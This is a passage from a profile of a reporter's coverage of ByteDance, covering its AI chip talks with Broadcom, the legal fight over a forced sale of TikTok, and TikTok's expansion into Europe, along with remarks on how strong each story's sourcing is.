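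Bloomberg's story noted that Broadcom had named ByteDance as a customer in press releases. According to The Edge Singapore's copy of the story, Broadcom's existing business with ByteDance was mostly in server and networking equipment. Bloomberg also reported that Broadcom had told investors in March 2024 about a new, unnamed customer for its AI chips, with deliveries to begin within months. The timing makes it hard to connect this customer to the ByteDance chip in Huang's story, which the companies were still only discussing in June.

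The story established that ByteDance was looking for a way to cope with the export controls, but it is unconfirmed whether the talks led to a signed deal or a finished chip.

### The fight over TikTok

The US government was also trying to make ByteDance sell TikTok's American business, arguing that a Chinese owner could hand over users' data or influence what they saw. Huang covered the dispute in spring 2024, and two of his stories on Fortune's page are about it.

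On April 22 he reported that TikTok had told its American staff it would sue if the bill forcing a sale became law. The company called the bill a "clear violation" of the free-speech rights of its 170 million American users. TikTok had filed its lawsuit by the time of Huang's next story, on May 8, so readers could soon check his report. He used the lawsuit to report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was living in Singapore and had kept his Chinese citizenship. Where Zhang lived mattered because the argument for a forced sale depended on how much control China had over the company.

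The lawsuit story was much better supported than the one about the chip talks. Anyone could read the filing, and a company that misleads a court takes a bigger risk than an anonymous source who misleads a reporter. The filing still gave TikTok's side, and the company had every reason to stress its founder's distance from Beijing.

ByteDance kept expanding outside the United States while it fought the law. In July 2024, Huang and Olivia Poh reported that TikTok planned to open its online shop in Spain and Ireland, which would make ByteDance a little less dependent on the US.

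The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's challenge in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his government looked for a deal. The dispute ended in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business. Oracle and other investors own most of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Fortune's list of Huang's stories stops in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether he covered the outcome.

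### AI safety, censorship and Chinese AI rules

None of the fifteen stories on that list is about AI safety, chatbot censorship or China's AI rules. Huang may have covered these subjects for Bloomberg in stories that Fortune didn't pick up or that came later, but no such stories are confirmed, nor are any public remarks by him on these subjects.

His work on games and the internet crackdown shows that he knows Chinese regulation well, but readers can't infer his view of AI rules from it. Reporting that a new limit wiped billions off Tencent's value doesn't show whether the reporter thinks the limit was a good idea, and the same is true of export controls in the Broadcom story.
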